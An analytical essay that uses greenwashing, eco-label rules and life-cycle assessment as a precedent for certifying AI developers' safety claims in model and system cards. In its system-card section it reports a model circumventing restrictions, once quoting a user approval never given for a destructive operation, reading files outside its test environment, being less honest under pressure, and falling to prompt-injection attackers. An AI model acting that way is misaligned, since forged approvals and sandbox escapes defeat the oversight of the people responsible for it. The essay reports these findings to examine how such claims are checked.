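# Greenwashing and Eco-Labels as a Precedent for Certifying AI Safety Claims

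## Eco-labels, model cards and claims a buyer cannot check

An environmental claim is any statement, image or label suggesting that a product is good for the environment or less harmful than others. An eco-label is a mark used to claim that a product meets some environmental standard. Sellers have used both for decades, sometimes for greenwashing, making a product or company look better for the environment than the evidence supports. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now make comparable claims about safety, mostly in model cards and system cards, which describe the uses, limits and test results of a model or a product built around one. In both cases, the seller knows far more than the buyer. The scholars Kira Matus and Michael Veale have looked to sustainability standards for lessons on certifying AI.

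Apple advertised its Apple Watch online in Germany as "our first CO2-neutral product", a claim buyers could not check from the watch itself. Checking it would mean adding up the emissions from making, shipping and charging the watch, then establishing that something else removes the same amount from the air. Apple relied on a project in Paraguay that plants eucalyptus on leased land, Reuters reported. Environmental campaigners sued, and the lease terms came out in court. According to heise online's *Greenwashing accusations with the Watch*, Apple admitted that it had secured only 25 percent of the project area for the long term; leases on the rest ran to 2029. The Frankfurt judges barred the claim on 26 August 2025, in a ruling that Apple could appeal. They reasoned, Trellis reported, that buyers understand such a claim in the light of the Paris climate agreement and so expect the compensation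 to last until about 2050. An Apple spokesperson, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, said the court had "broadly upheld our rigorous approach to carbon neutrality".

The safety example comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a single language model released with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reports that it monitored the model's use inside the company and found it circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual outputs). In one of these cases, a destructive operation needed the user's explicit approval, and the model quoted an approval that the user had never written.

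A customer cannot check the 0.01% because they cannot see the company's internal logs, the total number of completions or the definition of "circumventing" that the monitoring software applies. They also cannot reread a sample of the outputs that the software passed as harmless. That check is necessary because software that misses half of the cases reports half of the true rate.

### Credence properties and Akerlof's argument

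In "Information and Consumer Behavior" (1970), the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search properties, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience properties, which the buyer discovers only by using the product. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence properties, which the buyer cannot check even after using the product. One of their examples was surgery. A patient whose appendix has been removed feels the same afterwards whether or not it was diseased.

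A buyer of an Apple Watch can see its price in the shop and learns its battery life within weeks, but will never find out what happens to the trees in Paraguay. Similarly, a language model's price is public and a programmer quickly finds out how well it writes code, but hardly any customer will ever observe how much it could help someone build a chemical weapon.

George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970) shows how buyers' ignorance of quality can stop trade. In its example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at 1.5 times that, so both could gain from any sale. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart. At a price *p* (up to 2), only owners of cars with a quality of *p* or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. That average is worth 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, to a buyer, which is less than the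 price, so no cars are sold at any price.

False claims do the same damage, as a hypothetical shirt market shows. Suppose an ordinary shirt costs 10 dollars to make and sells for 10, while an organic cotton shirt costs 12 to make and would sell for 15 if buyers could be sure it was organic. They can't be sure, so if a share *s* of the shirts labelled "organic" really are organic, a sensible buyer offers 10 + 5*s* dollars. An honest maker covers the 12 dollars only if *s* is at least 0.4. A dishonest maker can put the label on an ordinary shirt for nothing and profit as long as *s* is above zero, so more of them enter the market. Once fewer than four labels in ten are true, honest makers sell at a loss and leave. The label is then worthless, and buyers who would have paid 15 dollars for an organic shirt that costs 12 to make can no longer find one.

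Akerlof pointed to guarantees, brand names and licences as remedies. Guarantees and brand names work well for experience properties, because a disappointed customer returns the goods or goes elsewhere. But they work badly for credence properties, because the customer never finds out that the product fell short, so someone else has to check.

### Three kinds of label, and who does the checking

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes voluntary technical standards, distinguishes three types of environmental label.

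Certified marks fall under ISO 14024. An outside programme sets criteria for a group of products, such as paints or printers, taking the product's whole life into account. It then licenses its mark to the products that meet them. Germany's Blue Angel and the EU Ecolabel work this way. Shoppers can see that a product passed, but not the figures behind the result.

ISO 14021 covers self-declared claims, which the seller writes, such as "recyclable" or "60% recycled material". The standard defines some common terms and excludes vague ones such as "environmentally friendly". The seller must have evidence for the claim, but no outsider has to check that evidence before the product goes on sale.

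Quantified declarations fall under ISO 14025, and builders and manufacturers use them more than shoppers do. The declaration is a table of results, without a verdict on whether the product is good. The results come from a life-cycle assessment (LCA), which calculates a product's environmental effects from raw material to disposal. Each result is given per functional unit, a stated quantity of service such as one square metre of flooring kept in use for fifty years. Products in the same category follow shared calculation rules so that buyers can compare them, and an independent verifier reviews the data.

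These labels differ largely in who does the checking. In first-party checking, the maker does it, as when a paint company tests its own paint. If the maker alone then declares that the paint meets a standard, that is self-certification. In second-party checking, the customer does it, as when a supermarket chain sends inspectors to the farms that supply it. In third-party verification, a body independent of both maker and buyer does it. When such a body formally states that a product or organisation meets a defined standard, the statement is called certification. In accreditation, an accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, approves and supervises the organisations that certify or test, such as a firm that certifies forests.

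### From model cards to system cards

AI documentation began with a modest proposal. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, observed that people often learned of a model's faults only after it was in use. They cited the case of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student whose face commercial recognition systems failed to detect, and who went on with other researchers to demonstrate disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The remedy that they proposed was a record of one to two pages to accompany every released model. It had nine sections:

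- model details
- intended use
- factors (the groups of people and the conditions that might change the results)
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The test results were the central part of a model card. Developers were to break them down by group and by combinations of groups, such as age and sex together, so that readers would see when a model with a good average did badly for some people. Mitchell and colleagues based the list of unsuitable uses partly on warning labels for food and toys. Developers could adapt the card to the case and did not have to reveal proprietary training techniques. None of the nine sections was for an outside check, although the card named the developer partly so that readers could infer conflicts of interest.

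The format spread, above all on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people download a model, which gives developers a commercial reason to write one. But *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 the site held more than 1.7 million models, and over half of its repositories had incomplete documentation.

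System cards arose from the complaint that model cards cover too little, since filters, interfaces, connected tools and monitoring also affect what reaches the user. Sidhpurwala and colleagues compare the model to the engine of a car. They credit Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, with formalising the system card on the argument that risk arises in the whole system. Meta's own 22 cards explain to general users how its services rank posts and videos. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, use the name for long reports of safety tests on a new model. Microsoft publishes similar material as "Transparency Notes", and Google mostly keeps to the term "model card". "Safety report" is a convenient general term for any document in which a developer states safety results. These reports have no common format, which makes it hard to compare two developers' products.

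Anthropic's card of September 2026 runs to more than 200 pages. Its chapters, apart from a short appendix, are these:

| Chapter | Pages | Subject | One reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | 11–13 | Training data, crowd workers, who ran the tests | Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house |
| 2. Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations | 14–44 | Weapons, automated AI research and other catastrophic risks, under the company's own policy | 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks; Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable |
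| 3. Cyber | 45–58 | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Equal to or better than the earlier Claude Mythos 5 across internal tests |
| 4. Safeguards and harmlessness | 59–76 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias | Undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than from recent Claude models |
| 5. Agentic safety | 77–89 | Misuse of the model as an agent; hostile instructions hidden in material that it reads | On one outside benchmark, a 1.0% chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
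| 6. Alignment assessment | 90–138 | Lying, cheating on tasks, evading oversight | Slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5, better than Claude Mythos 5 |
| 7. Model welfare assessment | 139–165 | The model's apparent preferences and distress | A mildly positive view of its own circumstances |
| 8. Capabilities | 166–205 | Coding, science, professional work | Better than its predecessors on most tests |

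The second chapter comes closest to certification. In it, Anthropic compares the model with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. It concludes that the model may be able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it cannot yet replace the rare experts whom a novel weapon would require. Anthropic set the thresholds and reached the verdicts itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that such verdicts are "ultimately" a matter of "vibes", since Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then makes a judgment, and a reader cannot tell which higher score would have changed it. He adds that the decisions are mostly good. He was reviewing the card for the successor model, which Anthropic announced on 9 November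 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That card covers the same subjects in much the same order.

The September card includes findings that an advertisement would probably leave out. Anthropic reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and raises its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". A few pages after the 1.0% in the table, the card reports that a stronger automated attacker, trained on the same coding scenarios used in the test, succeeded in 57% of attempts when Anthropic switched off one layer of protection and in 13% with that layer on. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic also added a public list of corrections, including to figures that carried the wrong model's name.

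Most of the checking is still first-party. Anthropic even had Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft of the alignment chapter with the company's internal discussions. The model's report described the chapter as accurate, with some reservations about omissions. This review may have been useful, but it was done by the company's own product. Outsiders also contributed, and their findings suggest that outside checks are worth having. One partner noticed that the new model had read files outside its test environment in one of thousands of trials, then searched its records and found that Claude Fable 5 had done the same thing earlier. Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity, but acknowledges that external evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught both this case and the more serious break-ins during cybersecurity tests.

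In ISO's terms, a system card is closer to a self-declared claim than to a quantified declaration. It reports many figures, as a quantified declaration does, but it lacks the shared category rules and independent verifier that make such declarations comparable.

### Greenwashing and safetywashing

The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in 1986, in an essay about hotel bathroom cards that ask guests to reuse their towels to help the environment. Reusing towels does save water, but it also cuts the hotel's laundry costs, and Westerveld objected to the green image that hotels gained so easily. A true claim about one practice can still give a false impression of the whole business.

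The term "safetywashing" is much newer than "greenwashing", on which it is modeled. Scholl (2022) proposed it in *Safetywashing*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. He expected that as AI safety attracted money and attention, more people would have reason to overstate how much their projects helped it. The highest-rated reply suggested disclosure as a remedy, through a questionnaire for researchers who claim that a paper reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe. In January 2023, another forum writer, who had drafted a post before noticing Scholl's, warned of the same problem under almost the same name. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in a paper also titled *Safetywashing*, use the word more narrowly, applying it to safety benchmarks whose scores mostly track a model's general ability. In the broad sense, safetywashing means making an AI system or company look safer than the evidence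 supports, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. An accurate safety report is not safetywashing merely because readers cannot check it, although those readers cannot tell it from an inaccurate one.

### What a reliable claim depends on

A buyer can rely on a claim about a credence property only if several conditions hold at once. The words need a defined meaning, which "neutral" lacked until a court supplied one. The measurement has to capture the quality that the words name; a count of eucalyptus trees planted this year is a poor measure of carbon stored in 2050. The test has to represent the product people buy and the conditions in which they use it. The report has to include all the results, with the bad next to the good. Someone independent has to check all this, and a false claim has to cost the seller more than it earns.

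Strength in one of these conditions does little to make up for weakness in another. Even an honest inspector cannot check a label that uses an undefined word, and a precise definition is no use if the seller picks which results to print. The fine needed to deter false labels depends on how often inspectors catch them. In the shirt market, a false label earns at most 5 dollars a shirt. If inspectors catch one false label in a hundred, the fine must exceed 500 dollars a shirt to make lying unprofitable. If they catch half, a fine above 10 dollars is enough.

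## Vague claims and labels without rules

A claim is falsifiable if some observation could show it to be wrong. The laundry detergent claim "100% recycled plastic bottles" is falsifiable because the maker's purchase records could contradict it. The bottled water slogan "We bring nature where you least expect it" is unfalsifiable because no fact about the water, the bottle or the company would make it untrue. Shoppers who care about the environment may still pay more for that water, so the seller can benefit from the slogan without risking a false claim.

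An unregulated mark also sets no standard that a product could fail to meet. One winemaker put an "environmental care" label on its bottles. The company's website listed several green certificates but not this label, which had no published rules behind it.

### What the Commission's 2020 study counted

McGuinn, McNeill and colleagues (2020) collected these examples for the European Commission in *Environmental claims in the EU*. In the first of two stages, assessors screened 1,305 products and services in web shops and 1,616 advertisements, covering 52 product categories and 15 countries. They found an explicit claim, in words or as a logo, on 35% of them. Another 45% had only suggestive colours or images, such as trees or water. In the assessors' quick judgment, 23% of all the items, or about two-thirds of those with an explicit claim, had at least one potentially misleading claim.

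In the second stage, national legal experts examined 150 of the claims, spending about a day on each. They asked whether the claim was clear, whether it was accurate and whether the company had substantiated it with evidence the public could find or obtain on request. They judged 80 of the 150 (53.3%) potentially misleading. They found 54 unclear, 47 inaccurate and 61 unsubstantiated, including 31 that failed on all three counts.

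One failure was enough for a claim to count as misleading. Twelve of the 80 were accurate and substantiated but badly worded. The claim that a washing powder was "gentle on our planet" failed on clarity, although the powder held the EU Ecolabel and its maker published detailed evidence.

The way the 150 claims were chosen is a more serious limit. The researchers gave priority to claims that the first assessors had already found misleading, and preferred claims with no law or official scheme behind them. They did this to learn how claims mislead, but the results cannot show how many claims across the market are misleading. The experts also had no technical training in the products, had to answer yes or no even in doubtful cases, and sometimes reached opposite verdicts on very similar wording.

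Later summaries left out these limits. The European Commission's *Green claims* page states that 53% of green claims give "vague, misleading or unfounded information", although the finding came from 150 hand-picked claims. The European Environmental Bureau's *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier* (2026), a press release from a federation of environmental groups, likewise applies "over half" to green claims in general. A second figure that often appears beside it needs similar care. In November 2020, consumer authorities examined 344 claims that they had picked because they already looked doubtful, and found that in 57.5% of cases the seller gave too little information to judge accuracy.

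The study has stronger evidence on how vagueness protects a seller. One expert refuted the "100% recycled" claim about a bottle using the company's own website, which gave the figure as 50%. Another refuted the claim that a refrigerator had "the highest energy class" by looking at its label, which read A++ when A+++ was the top class. The experts could check both claims because the words had a fixed meaning. But when an orange juice advertisement said "when you take care of nature, you get the best fruit", the expert could not even establish whether "best" referred to taste, health or the environment.

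However, giving a term a fixed meaning helps only people who know that meaning. An assessor in Italy accepted the term "eco-leather" on a pair of synthetic shoes, but a legal expert knew that Italian rules reserve it for real leather processed in certain ways.

### Where the figure of 230 labels comes from

According to the same Commission page, the EU has 230 sustainability labels, and half of all green labels offer weak or no verification. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) cites the source, an October 2021 preparatory study that assessed 232 active ecolabels and concluded that verification was weak or absent for almost half. According to the Ecologic Institute's project page, *Preparatory Study to Gather Evidence on Ways to Empower Customers*, its researchers analysed labels for electronics, food, furniture, textiles,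 tourism and several other product groups. The total of 230 seems to come from the Ecolabel Index, an online directory that listed about 230 labels for Europe in 2020.

The figure is a count of labels, so a label used on a handful of soaps counts as much as the EU's organic logo, which McGuinn and colleagues found on 6% of the food items they screened. The figure therefore doesn't show that half of all labelled goods carry a poorly verified label, but it does mean that shoppers have little reason to trust an unfamiliar one. The European Commission adds that consumers generally do not know the difference between labels with third-party certification and labels that companies award themselves. A company that pays for a strict audit therefore gains little more from its label than a rival that awards itself one.

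### How "organic" got a legal meaning in the United States

Until 2002, food sold as "organic" in the United States did not have to meet a single national standard. Only some states defined the term by law. Private certifiers set their own rules and disagreed about which substances a farmer could use and how long a field had to go without synthetic pesticides before its crops qualified.

Congress ordered a national standard for organic food in the Organic Foods Production Act of 1990, but writing one took a decade. The Department of Agriculture's first draft, in 1997, did not rule out genetically modified crops, irradiation or sewage sludge used as fertiliser. It drew more than 275,000 public comments, most of them hostile, and the final rule excluded all three.

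That rule, which took full effect in October 2002, replaced a general idea with conditions an inspector can check. The land must go three years without prohibited substances before the harvest, with exceptions named in a national list. Excluding water and salt, a food labelled "organic" must contain at least 95% organic ingredients, and one labelled "made with organic" ingredients at least 70%. All but the smallest farms must be certified by a certifier that the department has accredited, which inspects them every year.

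Even after "organic" was defined, it was hard to tell whether a particular truckload qualified, because the word describes how a crop was grown and organic maize looks just like ordinary maize. Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer with organic certification, sold more than $140 million of grain as organic between 2010 and 2017, but most of it was not organic. In August 2019 a federal judge sentenced him to just over ten years in prison. *The Washington Post* reported in 2017 that a shipment of 36 million pounds of soybeans had left Ukraine as an ordinary crop, passed through Turkey and reached California as organic.

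Shipments like that could go undetected because many brokers and importers who traded grain without processing it needed no certificate, so inspectors could not trace the grain from the farm to the mill. The department's Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule, issued in January 2023 with a compliance date of March 2024, covers most of these traders. It also requires an import certificate for organic shipments from abroad and unannounced inspections of at least 5% of certified operations a year. Certifiers must also compare how much an operation sells with how much it could have produced. A farm with 1,000 certified acres that yield 120 bushels of maize each cannot honestly sell more than 120,000 bushels of organic maize. "Organic" got a national definition 12 years after the Act, and extending the checks to most of the supply chain took two more decades.

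### The EU's ban on generic claims

The EU bans general green terms unless the seller holds recognised proof, which is quicker than defining the terms one at a time. The ban is in *Directive (EU) 2024/825 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the directive on empowering consumers for the green transition, which has applied since 27 September 2026. Clancy notes in *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law* (2026) that the directive is more prescriptive than its predecessor. Under the older rules, an authority had to show in each case that a claim was likely to change what an average consumer bought. The directive blacklists several kinds of claim, and authorities do not have to show this for them.

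A generic claim is one made in writing or speech, outside a sustainability label, without a clear and prominent explanation on the same advertisement, package or web page. "Climate-friendly packaging" is generic, while "100% of energy used to produce this packaging comes from renewable sources" is specific and the ban does not cover it. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) lists three ways to justify a generic claim: the EU Ecolabel, an officially recognised national or regional ecolabel such as Germany's Blue Angel, or top performance under another EU law, such as the best energy class. The proof must be relevant to the claim, so an ecolabel with no criterion for biodegradability does not justify calling a detergent "biodegradable".

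The blacklist also covers claims about a whole product that are true of only part of it, and claims that a product is climate neutral because the seller has paid to offset its emissions. In Apple's case, the Frankfurt judges had to decide how long buyers expect trees in Paraguay to stand. Under the new rule, judges can reject a claim that depends on such trees without deciding that question.

Labels must now come from a public authority or rest on a certification scheme. The European Union requires such a scheme to:

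- publish its terms and requirements
- admit any trader willing and able to meet them, on fair terms
- consult experts and stakeholders when it sets the requirements
- suspend or withdraw the label from traders who break the rules
- have compliance monitored by a third party that is independent of both the scheme's owner and the trader

According to the European Commission, a company may still own the scheme behind its label if a separate legal entity does the monitoring. Existing labels got no transition period.

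The directive leaves considerable gaps. Each scheme still sets its own requirements, so a careful independent audit against an easy standard would satisfy the directive. The rules cover marketing to consumers and normally leave out sustainability reports written for investors. Colours and pictures alone do not count as generic claims, and authorities must still judge them case by case. McGuinn and colleagues found no other kind of environmental claim on 45% of the items they screened. A seller who labels a shirt "50% recycled polyester" does not have to prove the claim to anyone before the shirt goes on sale.

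A companion law, the Green Claims proposal of March 2023, was meant to deal with that last gap. It would have required companies to support each explicit claim with scientific evidence that took the product's life cycle into account, and to have an accredited independent body check the claim before they used it. The European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims* records that Parliament backed the proposal in March 2024 by 467 votes to 65, while the member states' governments, meeting in the Council, wanted a simpler procedure for less complex claims. On 20 June 2025, three days before a third round of negotiations was due, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal, and the round never took place.

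The dispute was largely about the smallest firms. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not withdraw Green Claims Directive if micro-enterprises are excluded* (2025) reported within days that the Commission would keep the proposal if lawmakers exempted these firms, but that the Council no longer had a mandate to negotiate. The Commission's 2026 work programme still listed the proposal as pending. It was still not law in August 2026, and Gros (2026) wrote in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that only half of the two-part system had survived. The EU therefore restricts what companies may say, but their claims are mostly checked only after someone complains.

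### How AI developers word their safety claims

Language models have no standard that defines "safe" the way the organic standard defines "organic", and developers tend to compare new models with their own earlier ones. In November 2025 Google introduced Gemini 3 as "our most secure model yet", and Anthropic called Claude Opus 4.5 "the most robustly aligned model we have released to date", where "aligned" means roughly that a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI made a more exact comparison in 2023, reporting that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for disallowed content.

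All three statements compare a model with the same company's earlier models, so they could be true even if the model is still dangerous. McGuinn and colleagues describe a similar problem with the claim "more welfare", which was made for chicken without a stated standard of comparison. OpenAI did state its standard of comparison, but outsiders cannot repeat the count without the list of test requests.

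Capability thresholds look more precise. Three developers define nearly the same one, the point at which a model gives dangerous help with biological or chemical weapons to people who are not experts:

| Developer and document | Who receives the help | How much help counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, system card of September 2026 | People with basic technical training | Enough to "significantly help" them make a known weapon |
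| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework of April 2025 | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 | "Low to moderately resourced actors" | Uplift in set scenarios that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |

"Uplift" is the extra ability that a model gives someone beyond what they could do without it. Developers define it differently, which could lead to different verdicts. Anthropic and OpenAI describe the user by training and Google by resources, so a well-funded group with no biologists might fall under the first two definitions but not the third. Google also considers expected harm, which depends on both how many people would try to cause it and how much the model helps each of them. OpenAI compares models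 against a 2021 baseline, which prevents a developer from calling a new model harmless just because last year's models were nearly as dangerous. None of the definitions sets a numerical threshold, so two careful evaluators could disagree about whether the same test results amount to "meaningful" help.

Developers also differ in how they handle unclear evidence. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence of this. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the corresponding level. A reader who sees "below threshold" therefore needs to know whether the developer showed that the model lacks the ability or only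 failed to show that the model has it.

"No significant uplift" is also ambiguous, because "significant" can mean large or statistically distinguishable from chance. Suppose 20 volunteers plan a laboratory procedure with a model's help and 20 others plan it with only the internet. Eight of the first group succeed and four of the second, so the success rate is twice as high with the model. But with groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten, so a developer could truthfully report "no significant uplift".

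The EU's rule for generic claims suggests that AI developers could make vague safety claims clearer by putting the specification next to the claim, even without an agreed definition of "safe". A developer that claims "no significant uplift" could add "Eight of 20 biology students succeeded with the model and four of 20 without it". This takes little extra space and lets readers judge whether the trial was large enough to support the claim.

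### What an AI certificate certifies

Some AI companies also display certificates. The best known is probably for ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It requires a company to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and the effects of its systems on people, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An outside certifier checks whether the company has this management system and follows it. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold certificates covering some of their services.

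ISO/IEC 42001 does not limit how often a model may give harmful answers or require it to pass any specific safety test. It resembles the environmental standard ISO 14001, under which a steelworks can be certified for managing its pollution methodically and still pollute more than an uncertified competitor. "Organic" also certifies a process, but its rules apply to each product, so every certified carrot must come from land that meets them. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves much more for the company to decide, including how much risk to accept.

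The certification industry knows that buyers may confuse a certified management system with a certified product. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, bars clients from using the certifier's mark on a product in a way that suggests the product itself is certified. Product certification has a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065, which the EU's new directive gives as an example for sustainability labels.

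Other schemes assess the product itself. VDE SPEC 90012, which the German engineering association VDE published with partners in 2022, grades an AI system from A to G on qualities such as transparency, privacy, fairness and reliability. It sets no minimum grade, so it works more like an energy label than a pass-fail test.

There is little evidence on how people read AI labels. For *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people, recruited partly through the researchers' own networks. Most had technical jobs. The researchers showed them prototype labels, modelled on the EU's energy label, that rated image-recognition models for qualities such as accuracy and energy use. Most interviewees liked the simplicity. One compared the label to those on washing machines and called it "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". The interviewees'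 trust depended mainly on how usable the label was and who vouched for it, but they disagreed about whether the developer or a third party should do so.

Fischer and colleagues cite one earlier study in which trust labels raised people's trust in AI systems and another that found no evidence of such an effect. A possible explanation is that labels matter most for systems people already trust moderately, and do little for those they trust fully or not at all. Neither result shows whether people know what a label covers. If they read AI certificates the way shoppers read ecolabels, a certificate for a company's procedures may reassure them as much as a test of its model would.

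## Measurements that do not support the claim

The packaging maker Huhtamaki announced that "in most everyday scenarios, a paper cup has the lowest carbon footprint". The claim is testable, and the VTT Technical Research Centre of Finland had done a study for the company. But according to Foodservice Footprint's *Unpacking the problem with life cycle analyses*, the study, which Huhtamaki did not publish in full, showed clear benefits for reusable plastic cups. Such a mismatch between a claim and the measurements behind it can occur even when the measurements are correct.

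In an invented example, making a reusable cup emits 600 grams of carbon dioxide and each wash emits 20, while a disposable cup emits 30 grams in total. After *n* drinks, the reusable cup has caused 600 + 20*n* grams of emissions and the disposable cups 30*n*, so they break even at 60 drinks. An office worker who uses the reusable cup 500 times causes 21.2 grams per drink, while a festival visitor who loses it after 20 drinks causes 50 grams per drink. The same measurements can therefore support "reusable cups are better for the climate" or the opposite claim, depending on how many times people use each cup.

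Published break-even points range from about 10 uses to 350, partly because the cups differ. Resource Media's *The climate impact of a coffee cup* describes a study that put the figure at around 350 uses for a ceramic cup, 130 for steel and 20 to 36 for plastic. An Irish government assessment suggested 10 to 20, according to a minister's answer published by Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (2023). The break-even point also depends on the disposable cup, for which studies collected by Zero Waste Scotland give figures as low as 10 grams. In the invented example, a disposable cup of 25 grams instead of 30 would double the break-even point to 120 uses, and at 20 grams or less the reusable cup would never break even.

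### Five choices inside a life-cycle assessment

The number of uses matters because an LCA result refers to a quantity of service, called the functional unit. The reusable cup is 20 times worse than the disposable one per cup, at 600 grams against 30, but it can be better per drink served. People buy cups to drink from, so the comparison per drink is the relevant one. To make it, the analyst has to assume how often people will use each cup.

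The system boundary is the set of stages that a study counts. A "cradle-to-gate" study stops when the product leaves the factory, while a "cradle-to-grave" study continues through use and disposal. The cup that lasts 500 drinks scores 1.2 grams per drink in a cradle-to-gate study instead of 21.2, because washing is left out. In the study that Resource Media describes, washing caused over 90% of a reusable cup's emissions. *Challenge clusters facing LCA in environmental decision-making* cites the argument over cloth and disposable nappies as the classic case where the choice of boundary can change which product looks better.

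Allocation divides the effects of one process among its products. A dairy farm sells milk, but also meat from calves and old cows, and the analyst has to decide how much of the herd's methane belongs to each. The international standard ISO 14044 tells analysts to avoid the split if they can, for instance by studying parts of the process separately. Otherwise they should base it on a physical relationship between the products, and use something else, such as prices, only if that fails. The EU's rules for dairy products prescribe a formula based on the feed energy that milk and meat require, which *Quantification of the Environmental Impact of Feeding Yeast Probiotic Saccharomyces cerevisiae* applies:

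milk's share = 1 − 6.04 × (live weight of animals sold ÷ weight of milk sold)

Suppose a farm emits 1,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year and sells 800 tonnes of milk and 20 tonnes of live animals. The formula assigns 84.9% of the emissions to the milk, or 1.06 kilograms of emissions per kilogram of milk. Other studies, such as *Nutritional Life Cycle Assessment of Cow Milk in Northern Italy*, divide emissions by weight instead, which would assign 97.6% to the milk, or 1.22 kilograms per kilogram. The meat's footprint changes far more, from 7.55 kilograms per kilogram of live weight under the formula to 1.22 by weight. A beef seller could therefore cut the reported footprint by more than four-fifths by switching methods, without reducing the farm's emissions.

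A shirt maker can read its own electricity meter but usually knows little about the farm that grew the cotton, so the analyst fills the gap with background data, which are typical values from a database. *Systematic analysis of secondary life cycle inventories when modelling agricultural production* (Corrado, Castellani and colleagues, 2018) compared how three widely used databases describe wheat, barley, rapeseed and peas grown in France. Ecoinvent took its French data from a single region, while the other two used national information. Agri-footprint left out the production of machinery, seeds and pesticides. One database assumed that farmers leave the straw on the field, another that they remove all of it, and the third that they remove some. The paper also cites a study of the plastic PVC in which changing the dataset changed the results by between 10% and 100%.

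Weighting combines several kinds of damage into one score. Suppose shirt A causes 4 kilograms of carbon dioxide emissions and uses 2,000 litres of water, and shirt B causes 6 kilograms and uses 1,000 litres. The analyst first divides each figure by that of an average shirt, say 5 kilograms and 1,500 litres, a step called normalisation. If carbon and water count equally, shirt A scores 1.07 and shirt B 0.93, so B ranks as less harmful. If carbon counts for 70%, A scores 0.96 and B 1.04, and the order reverses. No measurement can show how many litres of water are worth a kilogram of carbon dioxide, so ISO 14044 does not allow weighting in studies that support public comparisons between products.

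### The Higg Index and the "less thirsty" T-shirt

The outdoor clothing company Norrøna advertised an organic cotton T-shirt as "less thirsty" than a conventional one. The figures behind this claim came from the Higg Materials Sustainability Index (Higg MSI), a tool for comparing fabrics that belonged to the Sustainable Apparel Coalition, an alliance of more than 250 organisations, including brands, suppliers and retailers. OsloMet's *Telling it like it is* recounts that Friends of the Earth Norway complained to the country's consumer authority, which found the marketing misleading and therefore illegal.

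In letters dated 14 June 2022, the Norwegian Consumer Authority warned both the coalition and the fashion chain H&M, which was using or planning to use the same data. The letter to the coalition, *Misleading marketing of organic cotton garments using Higg MSI data* (2022), said that the coalition could face penalties as an accessory if companies made similar claims after 1 September.

The Norwegian Consumer Authority's *Guidance to the Sustainable Apparel Coalition*, written later with its Dutch counterpart, lists what was wrong with the evidence:

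- The figures were global averages, but shoppers would take them as a description of the shirt in front of them.
- The data were out of date, and the coalition did not show that they were still valid.
- The index compared organic with conventional cotton using two studies from 2014 and 2012. The 2014 study stated that it did not intend such a comparison, which would have needed further work on uncertainty and on whether the two systems were equivalent.
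- The index showed shoppers four kinds of environmental impact and left out others that were relevant.

These faults can occur even when the arithmetic is correct. Organic cotton may need less irrigation on average, but a particular organic shirt may still come from a dry region where the farmer irrigates heavily. An advertisement that used the average to claim that this shirt took less irrigation would be wrong, although the average itself was correct.

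The coalition suspended the use of Higg MSI data in consumer marketing. Under the guidance, it would need an independent review of the data and method before resuming. Companies would also have to tell shoppers that the numbers were global averages, excluded impacts beyond the factory gate and covered only some impacts. The authorities recognised that so many explanations could overwhelm shoppers, so they recommended conveying much of this through the design of the display. The coalition eventually discontinued the label and later renamed itself Cascale.

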